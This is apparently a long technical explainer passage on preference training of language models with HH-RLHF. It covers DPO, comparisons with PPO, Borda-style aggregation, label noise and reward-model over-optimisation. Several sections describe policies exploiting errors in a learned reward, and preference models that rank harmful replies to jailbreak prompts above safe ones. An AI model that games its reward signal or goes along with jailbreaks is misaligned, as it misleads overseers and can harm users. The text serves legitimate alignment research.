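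For a real language model, nobody can calculate Z, because it is a sum over every possible reply. But the Bradley-Terry formula uses only the difference between two scores, and Z is the same for both replies to a prompt, so it cancels. Putting the rearranged scores into the preference model's loss gives the loss for Direct Preference Optimization, or DPO:

loss = −log sigmoid(β log(new(chosen) / old(chosen)) − β log(new(rejected) / old(rejected)))

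Everything in this expression is easy to compute. For each stored comparison, the program computes the probability of both replies under the policy and under a frozen copy of the starting model, then adjusts the policy to reduce the loss. The policy generates no replies during training, and its own probabilities replace the preference model.

At the start, the policy and the frozen copy are identical, so both ratios are 1 and the predicted chance of each choice is 50%. Each update raises the probability of the chosen reply relative to the rejected one. As in the preference model, pairs that the policy ranks wrongly have more influence. Rafailov and colleagues found that a version without this weighting could cause the model to degenerate.

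β determines how far the policy must move to fit a human choice. If the policy doubles the probability of the chosen reply and halves that of the rejected one, the predicted chance of the human choice rises to 80% at β = 1 but only to 53% at β = 0.1. To predict 73% at β = 0.1, the policy has to increase the ratio of the chosen reply's probability to the rejected one's by a factor of about 22,000.

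### Why DPO became popular

The main reason to use DPO instead of PPO is that it takes less memory and computation. PPO may need four models in memory at once: the policy, the frozen starting model, the preference model and the value network. DPO needs only the first two. PPO must also generate a reply for every prompt, which is slow, and *Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation* (Zhang, Zhou and Cai, 2026) describes it as unstable and sensitive to implementation details. According to *Reinforcement Learning for Scalable and Trustworthy Intelligent Systems* (2026), this complexity has led recent research towards efficient methods that learn from stored comparisons. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) also describes DPO as simpler to code and more stable to train.

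HH-RLHF suits DPO well because its pairs of chosen and rejected replies are all the data the DPO loss requires. A university group can download the dataset and train a policy without hiring anyone or building a reinforcement learning system.

DPO's early results were also good. Rafailov and colleagues trained Pythia-2.8B, a small open model, on HH-RLHF and used GPT-4 to compare its replies with the ones human raters had chosen in the test set. DPO was the only computationally efficient method whose replies GPT-4 rated above the chosen ones. It did about as well as generating 128 replies and keeping the one that a preference model scored highest.

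This experiment was not a fair test against PPO, though. Its only PPO policy was a public model trained by others on HH-RLHF, and the researchers found no setting at which it beat a Pythia-2.8B model that had no preference training. They used best-of-128 as a rough substitute for a good PPO policy.

Xu, Fu and colleagues later ran a more careful comparison in *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* (2024). They tuned PPO, mainly by using larger batches and adjusting how it scales rewards, and trained Llama-2-7B, an open model from Meta, on HH-RLHF with both methods. GPT-4 preferred the PPO policy's reply in 42% of cases and the DPO policy's in 30%, with 28% ties. Without the ties, PPO won 58% of the time, a score gap of only about a third of a point. GPT-4 also preferred both policies' replies to the dataset's chosen replies by more than two to one. On this dataset, DPO does somewhat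 worse than well-tuned PPO, but a group with little computing power might reasonably accept the difference.

### What DPO gives up

DPO directly adjusts only the probabilities of replies in the dataset. Xu and colleagues give an example with three possible replies. The starting model writes each of the first two half of the time and never writes the third, and the dataset contains one comparison, in which the first reply beat the second. The DPO loss reaches its minimum whenever the second reply has zero probability, however the policy divides the rest between the other two. A policy that writes the first reply 10% of the time and the third 90% of the time therefore minimizes the loss, even though nobody has judged the third reply.

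The ideal solution rules this policy out, since any multiple of a zero starting probability is still zero. The example is extreme because a real language model gives no reply a probability of exactly zero. But Xu and colleagues saw a milder version in a simulation with eight prompts and eight replies, in which DPO raised the probability of one reply outside the data from 0.11 to 0.23.

PPO can make a similar error, because a preference model may overrate a kind of reply that was absent from its training data. However, the PPO policy generates such replies during training, so the KL penalty applies to them. The benefit depends on the penalty's weight, and would be very small at Anthropic's 0.001.

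One remedy is iterative DPO. The policy writes several new replies to each prompt, a preference model picks the best and the worst, and the policy trains on these pairs with the DPO loss before the cycle repeats. In Xu and colleagues' experiments on HH-RLHF, a separate public preference model gave replies an average score of 0.611 for ordinary DPO, 0.678 for iterative DPO and 0.718 for PPO. *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (2026) also reports that training on a policy's own new replies works better than training on stored ones, but that existing methods may get worse after several rounds.

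An obvious explanation is that the policy learns from its own mistakes. *Large Language Model Post-Training* (2026) argues that such updates expose ranking errors that fixed comparisons tend to hide. Zhang and colleagues tested whether this explanation is complete. They relabeled the pairs in HH-RLHF with a strong preference model so that they knew the "true" preferences, then trained Pythia models with ordinary DPO and with three rounds of iterative DPO. The iterative version did better, even though both methods began with the same labels.

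The extra rounds added no new information about the true preferences, since the iterative method's preference model was trained on those same labels. But Zhang and colleagues found that this separate model was more accurate on newly written replies than the scores implied by a DPO policy. They conclude that DPO loses quality partly because it has no separate preference model and partly because it doesn't use new replies. The strong preference model that assigned the labels followed the Bradley-Terry formula, so the experiment can't show whether the separate model keeps its advantage when human choices don't fit that formula.

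Iterative DPO also loses some of the simplicity that made DPO attractive. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) notes that repeated calls to a human or automated judge add to the cost, and describes a compromise in which developers generate one batch of the policy's replies before training and mix it with older data. When the judge is a preference model trained on HH-RLHF, the labels on the new replies are still based on human judgements from 2022.

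### Imitating the chosen replies first

Most of these later experiments first train a base model to imitate the chosen replies, which Anthropic's original work did not do. This step raises the probability of each word in those replies and does not use the rejected ones. Bai and colleagues considered how they trained their own initial model much closer to prompting than to imitation.

Developers using DPO have a particular reason to take the extra step, because the method works best when the frozen starting model resembles the model that wrote the stored replies. Users of HH-RLHF don't have Anthropic's model, so Rafailov and colleagues recommend training a substitute to imitate the chosen replies. Xu and colleagues tested DPO on SafeRLHF, a different collection of comparisons. It produced safe replies 55% of the time when it started from a model trained on unrelated instructions, and 72% when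 that model had first imitated safe replies from the collection. PPO produced safe replies more than 99% of the time from either starting point.

Imitation also teaches the model whatever is wrong with the chosen replies. When Li and colleagues ran an automated toxicity detector on their training data, it flagged 5.7% of the chosen replies and 8.6% of the rejected ones. A preference model or DPO can learn from that difference, but a model trained by imitation learns to reproduce the flagged chosen replies along with the rest.

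Li and colleagues tested four open models before training, after imitation, and again after PPO or DPO. The finished models agreed with stereotypes more often and answered factual questions less accurately, but most of both changes had already appeared after imitation. Someone who tested only the finished models could easily attribute these changes to preference training. Anthropic's 2022 models skipped the imitation step, so such results are weak evidence about the original method.

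## What a choice between two replies fails to record

The only information about human preferences that PPO and DPO use is the record of which reply a worker chose. That record doesn't show how strongly the worker preferred one reply, why they preferred it, what instructions they were following, or whether they misclicked.

### How strongly people prefer a reply

Suppose many people compare the same two replies. Sixty percent slightly prefer A, 40% strongly prefer B, and everyone picks the reply they prefer. The Bradley-Terry loss is lowest when the preference model predicts a 60% chance of someone choosing A, so the model learns to score A higher than B by ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. It would learn the same gap if the 40% preferred B only slightly.

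Suppose 60 of 100 people prefer reply A, which is worth 1 point to each of them, and the other 40 prefer reply B, which is worth 10 points to each of them. The preference model still favours A, although A provides 60 points in total and B provides 400.

Reinforcement learning can turn this small lead into near-certainty. With a KL penalty weight of 0.1, ideal training multiplies the ratio of A's probability to B's by about 58, so a policy that started by writing the two equally often would end up writing A 98% of the time. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) points out that optimisation can magnify errors that look minor while the scores are being learned.

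*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) gives the example of a chatbot that advises students on college admissions. Most of its users have high incomes and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid program for low-income students. Training on their feedback makes the chatbot mention the grant less, which slightly pleases the majority but badly hurts the students who need the money. The paper also warns that catering instead to whoever has the most extreme preferences could be dangerous.

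A choice between two replies doesn't record how strongly someone prefers one to the other. If 60% of people slightly prefer reply A and 40% strongly prefer reply B, B can be the better reply on average. If the 60% strongly preferred A and the 40% slightly preferred B, A would be better on average, but people would make the same choices. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always recover the average ranking from comparisons alone, even with unlimited data.

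The proof assumes that people always choose the reply they prefer. In practice, someone with a slight preference will sometimes pick the other reply, so choices do carry some information about how strong a preference is. Suppose A's supporters favour it by half a point and B's supporters favour it by three points. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, A's supporters choose it 62% of the time and B's supporters choose it 95% of the time. A then wins only 39% of the comparisons, and the preference model correctly favours B.

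But inconsistency doesn't always make the method work. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (2025) shows that even if everyone follows the Bradley-Terry formula, their choices contain too little information to maximise the average benefit perfectly when people differ. In *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025) prove that the average ranking can't be learned from anonymous choices, although a partial correction is possible when developers know which pairs of choices came from the same person. The public HH-RLHF comparisons don't identify the workers who made them.

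Anthropic used its workers' ratings of preference strength only to drop the weakest comparisons. This probably removed some careless choices, but it could also reverse the majority's preference. If most workers preferred reply A but gave the weakest rating, and the rest preferred reply B more strongly, only the choices for B would remain in the data. Dropping near-ties also removes the examples that would best teach a preference model to give two replies similar scores.

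### Why they prefer it

Two replies usually differ in many ways at once, and the record doesn't show which difference mattered. A worker who picks the longer of two recipes may have wanted more detail, liked its friendly opening, or noticed that the other left out the oven temperature.

People are good at guessing the reasons behind a choice. *From Weights to Words* (Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas, 2026) gives the example of a student who chooses Brown University over Penn State. Anyone would guess that the student liked Brown's small classes, not its earlier place in the alphabet. The standard Bradley-Terry model, however, treats every difference between the two options as an equally plausible cause of the choice.

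Many comparisons can narrow down the reasons for people's choices if the differences between replies vary independently. If detailed replies are nearly always longer too, the data can't separate a preference for detail from a preference for length. Asking people for their reasons is more direct. Wojtowicz and colleagues showed people a model's guesses about why they had made a choice and let them correct the guesses. These corrections improved predictions of later choices in experiments on moral dilemmas and films, each with about 450 people. But researchers can no longer ask Anthropic's 2022 workers why they chose the replies they did.

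### Two tasks and one score

Siththaranjan and colleagues use the term "hidden context" for anything that affects a person's choice but that the preference model doesn't receive. The person's income is hidden context in the Pell Grant example. In HH-RLHF, it includes the worker's instructions, which differed between the helpfulness and red-teaming tasks. Developers often merge the data from the two tasks without including in the model's input which task produced each comparison.

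To test this effect, the researchers trained three preference models on HH-RLHF, one on helpfulness data, one on harmlessness data, and one on an equal mixture. Each model then scored pairs of replies, one safe and one harmful, to jailbreak prompts, which are requests worded to trick a chatbot into misbehaving. The jailbreak rate below is how often the model scored the harmful reply higher. Helpfulness accuracy is how often its higher-scored reply was the one workers chose in the helpfulness test set.

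| Training data | Jailbreak rate | Helpfulness accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Harmlessness only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |

The model trained on both parts lost little accuracy on helpfulness but still ranked the harmful reply higher a quarter of the time. The harmful replies answered the question, which the helpfulness data had trained the model to favour. The model trained on harmlessness data resisted jailbreaks, but its judgements of helpfulness were no better than chance.

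These results cover only preference models, since the experiment didn't train any policies. The missing task label also matters less on ordinary prompts, because a model can usually tell a request for a recipe from one for help with a burglary. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* reports that models trained on both parts learned when each quality mattered, and that larger models handled the mixture better. Jailbreaks are difficult because they make a harmful request look like an ordinary request for help.

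One remedy is a preference model that outputs a range of possible scores for each reply. A wide range suggests that hidden context matters. On the combined helpfulness and harmlessness data, the text of the replies explained 53% of the variation in one such model's scores, compared with 89% on the helpfulness data alone and 77% on the harmlessness data alone. Scoring each reply by the bottom of its range reduced the jailbreak rate to 20.3% for this model and to 13.4% for another version. Both had a helpfulness accuracy of about 66% when scored this way.

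HH-RLHF users can also avoid this problem more simply. The public release keeps the two tasks in separate subsets, so a developer can train one preference model on each and decide how to combine their scores. Differences between individual workers are harder to recover because the release doesn't identify which worker made each choice.

### Preference training as a voting rule

When people disagree, fitting one set of scores to their choices in effect combines those choices by a voting rule. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that Bradley-Terry training ranks replies by a rule called Borda count, which scores each reply by the chance that a randomly chosen person prefers it to a randomly chosen alternative.

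The proof is short. Suppose there is unlimited data on every pair of replies to one prompt, and the model can give each reply any score. Write P(y over z) for the share of people who prefer reply y to reply z. Setting the slope of the loss to zero gives, for every reply y,

average over z of sigmoid(r(y) − r(z)) = average over z of P(y over z)

The left side is y's average predicted win rate, which rises with r(y), and the right side is y's Borda count. A reply with a higher score therefore always has a higher Borda count. The averages have to match, but the predictions for individual pairs can still be wrong.

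*Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) gives an example with five people and three colours. Two people rank the colours red, green, blue, and the other three rank them blue, red, green. Red wins seven of its head-to-head votes, blue six and green two, so red has the highest Borda count even though most people's favourite is blue. Solving the equations for this example gives red a score 0.31 above blue's and 1.55 above green's.

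| Pair | People choosing the first colour | Fitted model's prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Red or green | 100% | 82% |
| Red or blue | 40% | 58% |
| Blue or green | 60% | 78% |

The model predicts that most people would choose red over blue, but three out of five chose blue. More data of the same kind would not correct this, because the model's scores already fit the choices as well as any scores can.

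Whether red is the wrong answer depends on what an assistant should do when its users disagree. Nobody ranked red last, and two people ranked blue last. Halpern and colleagues describe Borda as favouring replies that many people find acceptable over replies with a narrower majority of strong supporters. That seems reasonable for an assistant that must give everyone the same answer. Critics usually object that the rule rewards blandness. In an example from Shirali and colleagues, one group of users loves long summaries, an equally large group loves short ones, and a third slightly prefers medium ones. Borda picks medium, although long and short summaries both have higher average value. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) lists failure to follow majorities as a known defect that preference training inherits from Borda.

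The Borda ranking also depends on which alternatives people see. In another example from Shirali and colleagues, two groups of users disagree about two replies. Increasing the share of a third reply in the data from 2% to 4% reverses the ranking of the other two, even with unlimited data. The same happens with DPO, which also follows the Borda ranking. Halpern and colleagues raise a related concern about near-duplicates. A language model may word one answer in dozens of ways, which would give that answer extra weight as an alternative. In HH-RLHF, the alternatives came from Anthropic's models, so a reply's score partly reflects what those models tended to write in 2022.

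Researchers have since looked for ways to change the voting rule. *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (2026) describes a 2025 method that reweights the Bradley-Terry loss to protect against near-duplicates. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) discusses a deeper difficulty, which is that no set of scores can represent a cycle of majority preferences. One majority may prefer A to B, another B to C, and a third C to A. The paper cites a proof that, for general preferences, cycles become almost certain as the number of raters grows.

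All these results describe an idealised case. HH-RLHF usually records one person's choice for each pair of replies, so a preference model must generalise from similar conversations. The theory shows which ranking training would approach with much better data, and even that ranking is a debatable compromise.

### How many of the labels are wrong

Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference*, estimate that 38.97% of the labels in HH-RLHF may be wrong. They flagged 125,334 of 321,600 samples. The public training set has 160,800 comparisons, exactly half the number of samples. The paper's preference models score one reply at a time, so each comparison probably became two samples, a chosen reply labelled good and a rejected reply labelled bad.

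The researchers flagged labels with Cleanlab, a software library for finding mistakes in datasets. Cleanlab flags a label when a classifier that was not trained on that example predicts a different label with enough confidence. Either the original label or the classifier's prediction could be wrong.

Splitting the comparisons into separately labeled replies would make classification much harder. Chehbouni and colleagues judged 43.7% of the chosen versions they read in the harmlessness part to be harmful, so many bad replies there would be labeled "good". An accurate classifier would label them bad, and Cleanlab could then flag the "good" labels as errors even where the chosen reply was the better of the two.

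The results for other datasets fit this explanation. Pan and colleagues flagged only 1% to 6% of samples in three datasets that include ratings of individual replies, but 48% in SHP, a collection of paired Reddit comments. The 39% figure probably results more from turning comparisons into verdicts on single replies than from careless work. The 63% agreement between Anthropic's researchers and its workers is better evidence that the choices are unreliable, though the disagreements could be mistakes or differences of opinion.

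Preference models can tolerate many random labeling mistakes. In *Towards Data-Centric RLHF*, Shen, Sharma and Qin (2024) swapped the chosen and rejected replies in 30% of the training comparisons. On HH-RLHF, the four preference models they tested kept between 79% and 93% of their best accuracy.

Keeping 79% or even 93% of a model's best accuracy is less impressive than it sounds, because guessing already gives 50%. If the best accuracy were 70%, those shares would leave 55% and 65%. Models trained on the other three datasets mostly kept more of their accuracy. HH-RLHF models also lost confidence faster than those trained on two of the other datasets, and Shen and colleagues suggest that HH-RLHF's labels may have been noisier to begin with.

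A short calculation shows why a reward model can tolerate randomly swapped labels but becomes less confident. Suppose people choose A over B 73% of the time, which corresponds to a score gap of 1. If 30% of the labels are swapped at random, A wins 0.7 × 73% + 0.3 × 27%, or about 59%. The model still ranks A first, but the gap shrinks to about 0.37. In reinforcement learning, shrinking all the gaps by this factor has the same effect as making the KL penalty almost three times as strong.

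The calculation holds only for random mistakes, not for habits that many workers share, such as preferring confident answers to correct ones.

### When people disagree with each other and with themselves

Many apparent errors in preference labels are differences of opinion. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) studied MultiPref and HelpSteer2, two datasets in which several people judged each pair of replies. People disagreed on 39% of the pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2, not counting slight preferences in opposite directions as disagreement. In the samples of these pairs that the researchers read, more than 75% of the disagreements involved matters such as how long or complex an answer should be, or what an unclear prompt was asking for. Errors in the replies played a part in 14% of the sampled MultiPref cases and 24% of the HelpSteer2 cases.

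Standard preference models scored one reply clearly higher than the other even when people had split between them, including when Zhang and colleagues trained the models on every individual judgement instead of the majority vote. The Bradley-Terry formula allows two divisive replies to have equal scores, so the models must have failed to learn which pairs were divisive. This is even harder to learn from HH-RLHF, which records only one person's choice for each pair and so can't show a split.

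People also contradict themselves. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, argue that raters often have no settled preference and make one up when asked. They looked at cases in two datasets, PRISM and PluriHarms, where the same person had rated similar material more than once. In PRISM, where people rate chatbot replies, the person's two scores differed by at least 15 points in 20% of the similar pairs. One person rated the same reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions.

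In PluriHarms, people rate how harmful a prompt is from 0 to 100. The overall inconsistency rate is 36%, but this includes pairs of prompts that differed in harmfulness. Among pairs with the same meaning, 17% of the ratings differed by more than 30 points. One person gave 100 to a request for help sabotaging a nuclear reactor and 0 to a reworded version.

Such inconsistency matters most when it skews ratings in one direction. Less consistent raters judged the PluriHarms prompts 13 points less harmful on average, and removing the most inconsistent raters changed the majority's verdict on 18.6% of the prompts. Personal characteristics barely predicted who would be inconsistent, so developers would struggle to screen out such raters when hiring. However, Ghafouri and colleagues did not test whether removing the most inconsistent raters produces a better preference model.

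The study did not test HH-RLHF, so none of these percentages apply directly to it. Common preference datasets rarely include two judgments of the same reply by the same person, so researchers can't measure this inconsistency in them. Anthropic's workers chose between replies, and Christiano and colleagues found that people compare more consistently than they score. But the workers had to decide for themselves what "harmful" meant, and may well have changed their minds.

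### Preferences that the data cannot reveal

A choice between two replies can reveal a preference only about something that differs between them. If both replies are polite, the choice contains no information about politeness. *What's In My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli et al., 2026) therefore distinguishes the preferences a dataset can measure from those people express in it. A dataset can measure a preference for politeness if its pairs often differ in politeness, and people express that preference if they tend to choose the politer reply.

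Their method finds both kinds without anyone deciding in advance what to look for.

1. **Find the differences.** A program converts each reply into a long list of numbers representing its meaning and subtracts one list from the other. A small neural network called a sparse autoencoder then learns to summarise these differences using 32 features, with about four active for each pair.
2. **Describe them in words.** A language model reads five pairs in which a feature is strong and proposes a description, such as "uses emojis". Another model applies the description to 300 other pairs, and the researchers discard features whose descriptions don't match.
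3. **Relate them to the choices.** A statistical model estimates how much each feature changes a reply's chance of winning, after accounting for differences in length.

The first two steps show which preferences a dataset can measure, without using human choices, and the third shows the preferences people expressed. The researchers removed prompts with objectively correct answers, then applied the method to HH-RLHF and six other datasets, including LMArena, a collection of votes by users of a public website for comparing chatbots.

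| Dataset | Feature of the reply | Change in win rate | How often it occurs |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | Gives direct advice instead of asking clarifying questions | +7% | 24% |
| HH-RLHF | Expresses uncertainty or deflects instead of answering | −14% | 23% |
| HH-RLHF | Engages with violent or illegal requests instead of refusing | −14% | 9% |
| LMArena | Refuses the user's request | −31% | 16% |
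| LMArena | Uses headings, lists and bold text | +19% | 45% |

The change in win rate is the win rate of replies that have more of the feature than their rival, minus the win rate of replies that have less. A change of −14% means that the reply with more of the feature wins about 43% of the time and its rival wins 57%.

Workers may have rejected uncertain replies because they wanted an answer when one was available, but Movva and colleagues warn that a preference model could learn to penalise all doubt, including honest doubt. The average figure for uncertainty may also hide opposite preferences in the two parts of HH-RLHF. Confused and evasive replies were often chosen in the harmlessness part, so the penalty for deflecting is probably larger in the helpfulness part than the average suggests.

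These features also leave much of HH-RLHF unexplained. Predictions of workers' choices based on them scored 0.587, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, while an ordinary preference model scored 0.789. The features captured only 30% of that model's improvement over guessing, compared with 93% on LMArena. One likely reason is that they describe replies without their prompts, and whether a direct answer is good depends on the question. The win rates are also correlations, so they don't prove that a feature caused anyone's choice.

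HH-RLHF workers tended to reject replies that went along with violent or illegal requests, while LMArena users strongly disliked refusals, even of toxic requests. The instructions probably explain much of the difference, since Anthropic asked red-teaming workers to judge harm, while LMArena users vote for the reply they like. A developer who mixes the two datasets adds another kind of context that the choices don't record.

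Relabelling can help when people express an unwanted preference. The researchers reversed the labels on up to 1,000 LMArena choices in which the refusal feature was strongest, then trained a preference model on the relabelled data. Its accuracy on a safety test, where guessing gives 25%, rose from 8.9% to 46.2%, with no measurable loss on other tests.

Relabelling can't help when the replies don't differ in the relevant way, and whether they do depends on how developers produce them. For both PRISM and another dataset, Community Alignment, people were asked to start conversations about values. PRISM's replies came from 21 language models and differed mainly in style, tone and willingness to answer. Community Alignment's replies came from a single model prompted to reflect diverse values, and they differed more in what they recommended.

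Anthropic generated both replies in each pair with its own closely related models. Shen and colleagues found that the paired replies in HH-RLHF are much more alike than those in UltraFeedback, a dataset of replies from various models. Similar pairs can still be useful, and training on only the more dissimilar ones gave little benefit except to the smallest preference model. But relabelling the 2022 pairs could only correct judgements about differences those pairs already contain. A developer would need new replies to learn what people think of other qualities.

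## What goes wrong when the policy outgrows the data

A preference model learns from replies that earlier models wrote, then scores the replies of a policy that keeps changing. It can rank the replies in the dataset well and still reward the wrong replies later in training.

### How often the preference model is right

Replies become harder to rank as the models writing them improve. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* reports that Anthropic's final preference model, trained on all three batches of data, agreed with workers on 74% of held-out comparisons between the initial model's replies. Its accuracy fell to 70% on replies that an earlier preference model had selected, and to 67% on replies from the weekly policies. The public six-billion-parameter model that Li and colleagues used had a similar accuracy of 69%.

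These figures are better than they look, because people's choices are partly unpredictable. If every pair of replies differed by one point in true score, people following the Bradley-Terry formula would choose the better reply only 73% of the time. No preference model could predict their choices more accurately than that. On the roughly 320 comparisons that Anthropic's researchers also judged, the largest preference model agreed with the researchers slightly more often than the crowdworkers did. Training on thousands of choices may have averaged out some of the workers' individual mistakes.

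More data of the same kind improves accuracy only slowly. For helpfulness, Bai and colleagues fitted the formula

accuracy ≈ 0.72 + 0.007 log(P / 10¹¹) + 0.015 log(D / 80,000)

where P is the number of parameters in the preference model and D is the number of comparisons. If the logarithms are natural ones, doubling the comparisons adds about one percentage point and doubling the parameters adds about half a point.

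### Why high scores are less reliable

Reinforcement learning depends on the preference model being well calibrated as well as accurate, meaning that its predicted probabilities match how often people prefer one reply to another. Anthropic's models came close to this on ordinary comparisons, but training pushes the policy towards replies with unusually high scores, where the dataset has few comparisons.

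When Bai and colleagues looked only at pairs in which both replies scored above some threshold, the preference model's accuracy fell as they raised the threshold. They suggest this happens because good replies differ in subtler ways, the dataset contains few of them, and two high-scoring replies tend to have similar scores. More comparisons of good replies would fix only the shortage of examples. Similar scores would lower accuracy even in a perfectly calibrated model.

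Human comparisons give clearer evidence that high preference model scores are unreliable. Crowdworkers compared snapshots of Anthropic's final policies from different points in training. Their choices showed that the policies improved, but by much less than the scores predicted.

Part of this gap came from how Anthropic made the predictions. The preference model had scored single replies at the end of conversations that other models had written, while in the workers' test the competing models wrote the whole assistant side. The gap shrank significantly when the researchers scored the workers' actual conversations instead.

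Some of the rest may come from the formula's assumption that score gaps add up, which can make its predictions more lopsided than people's actual preferences. The remainder is the preference model's own error in scoring the new replies.

### Surface features that sway the score

*SEAL* (Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues, 2025) measured how often a preference model contradicts the human choices in HH-RLHF. It studied two small models (435 million parameters each) from the open-source project OpenAssistant. OpenAssistant trained the earlier model on three other datasets and the later one on those three plus HH-RLHF.

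Training on HH-RLHF raised the model's agreement with the human choices from 57% to 74% of the dataset's 160,800 comparisons. It still disagreed with the human choice in the other 26%, even though it had trained on those comparisons. The researchers also asked GPT-4 Turbo, an OpenAI model, which replies were helpful and harmless. The last column of the table covers only the comparisons where GPT-4 Turbo favoured one reply, about 27% of the total.

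| Earlier model | Later model | Share of comparisons | GPT-4 Turbo agrees with the human choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed with people | Agreed | 48% | 86% |
| Contradicted people | Agreed | 26% | 74% |
| Contradicted people | Contradicted | 18% | 34% |
| Agreed with people | Contradicted | 8% | 47% |

When both preference models disagreed with the human label, GPT-4 Turbo usually did too, so many of these disagreements may reflect questionable labels. However, GPT-4 Turbo may share some of the preference models' biases. Revel and colleagues also read pairs themselves and found the two responses in many of them nearly impossible to tell apart.

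To find out what drives the scores, the researchers had GPT-4 Turbo label each text for 19 features, then estimated each feature's effect with the others held constant. The earlier model scored harmless text 0.85 points below harmful text, while the later one scored it 2.09 points above. The advantage of eloquent text fell from 1.40 points to 0.81. Training on HH-RLHF therefore made the model score harmless text higher and weakened a preference for eloquence learned elsewhere. The remaining 0.81 points is still a large advantage, equivalent to a 69% chance of choosing the more eloquent of two otherwise similar replies.

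Revel and colleagues then had another language model reword 1% of the pairs while keeping their meaning. The preference model's agreement with the human choices dropped from 74% to 71%. Only changes in positive tone had a clear effect. When the chosen reply became less positive, or the rejected one more positive, the odds that the model would newly contradict the human choice rose by 12% or 13%. This is a modest effect in a small model, but even a weak bias can lead a policy to adopt a cheerful tone in every reply.

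Larger preference models also make mistakes on unfamiliar text. Anthropic's researchers wrote a fluent but inaccurate account of US presidential elections, and their preference models scored it much higher than a reply admitting ignorance. Bai and colleagues point out that these models had been trained only on replies written by language models, so human-written text of this kind was outside their training data.

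### How a policy exploits errors in the score

Even random scoring errors cause trouble once training pushes a policy toward high scores. Suppose a reply's score is its true quality plus an independent error, and both follow bell curves of the same width. A reply that scores three points above average is then expected to be only 1.5 points above average in true quality, because error accounts for the other half of its lead.

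Over-optimisation means training a policy against a learned score past the point where real quality stalls or falls, even though the score keeps rising. If error accounted for half of every gain in the score, real quality would still improve, but only half as much as the score. Real quality falls only if the errors are larger among rare, extreme replies than among ordinary ones.

Asking people to judge a policy throughout training is slow and expensive, so Bai and colleagues used only preference models to look for over-optimisation. They split the static data in half and trained a preference model on each half. They then trained policies to score well on one model and used the other to check the policies' replies.

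The preference model used for training and the one used for checking agreed closely at first. After about 150,000 training samples, they began to diverge, and the training model gave the replies higher average scores. The checking model had no influence on the policy, so the gap suggests that the policy had learned to exploit errors specific to the training model. The researchers repeated the experiment with models of seven sizes, from 13 million to 52 billion parameters, and found that larger preference models were harder to exploit. Policies trained against small preference models eventually scored poorly under the largest one.

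The experiment could understate the problem, because both halves of the data came from the same workers and chatbots. If the two preference models shared an error, the policy could exploit it without their scores diverging. The experiment could also overstate the problem, because each preference model had only half the usual data, which probably made it easier to exploit. The policies wrote at most 32 tokens per reply, compared with 128 in Anthropic's other runs, so the 150,000 figure may not apply elsewhere.

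Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*, tracked a preference model's errors more directly. For each of four datasets, including both parts of HH-RLHF, they trained an 11-billion-parameter preference model, treated its judgements as correct and used it to relabel the data. They then trained a smaller preference model on the new labels and a policy on the smaller model's judgements. As the policy moved away from the original data, the smaller model ranked the policy's replies less accurately.

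### The square-root relation

In Anthropic's experiments, the preference model's score rose roughly in proportion to the square root of the KL divergence for much of training, so doubling the gain took about four times as much divergence.

Bai and colleagues explain this by considering a small change of size t in the policy. Nobody had optimised the starting policy for this score, so a change in the right direction raises the score in proportion to t. The KL divergence starts at zero, its lowest possible value, so it grows in proportion to t². The score therefore grows in proportion to the square root of the KL divergence.

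The ideal policy from the derivation of DPO gives the exact relation in a simple case. Suppose the scores of the starting model's replies follow a bell curve with standard deviation σ. Multiplying each reply's probability by exp(t × score), and rescaling so that the probabilities add up to 1, raises the average score by tσ² and produces a KL divergence of t²σ²/2. Eliminating t gives

gain in score = σ × √(2 × KL)

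A KL divergence of 2 thus buys a gain of two standard deviations, and a KL divergence of 8 buys four.

Bai and colleagues noticed that the curve looks much like the one produced by writing several replies and keeping the best. They conjectured that training at this stage may mostly make the policy favour good behaviour it was already capable of, and that a departure from the square-root relation might signal new skills. They also guessed that the relation might set an upper limit on the score at any given KL divergence, which is true when scores follow a bell curve.

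### How far a fixed dataset can take a policy

The square-root relation describes the preference model's score. In 2022, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, studied what happens to real quality. They used a fixed "gold" reward model in place of human judges. The gold model labelled the comparisons, another preference model learned from those labels, and the researchers then optimised policies for the learned score. With reinforcement learning, the gold score followed the curve

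R(d) = d × (α − β log d), where d = √KL

The constants α and β depend on the preference model's size and the amount of data. The gold score rises almost in a straight line at first, peaks at d = exp(α/β − 1), and then falls. The curve returns to zero at d = exp(α/β), which is about 2.7 times as far out and about 7.4 times the KL divergence. If the formula holds that far, a policy at that point has lost all the gold score it gained.

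Gao and colleagues also found that larger policies peaked at about the same KL divergence as smaller ones. In these experiments, adding a KL penalty let the policy reach a higher learned score at a given KL divergence but didn't measurably improve the gold score. The penalty can still stop a policy from moving too far from its starting point.

Gao and colleagues found no simple rule for how the amount of data affects the curve. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. In their simplified model, the true quality of possible replies follows a bell curve, and each reply suits a given prompt with probability p. With M comparisons and a KL limit of K, they prove that

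gain in quality ≤ σ × √(2 × min(K, log(1 + 2pM)))

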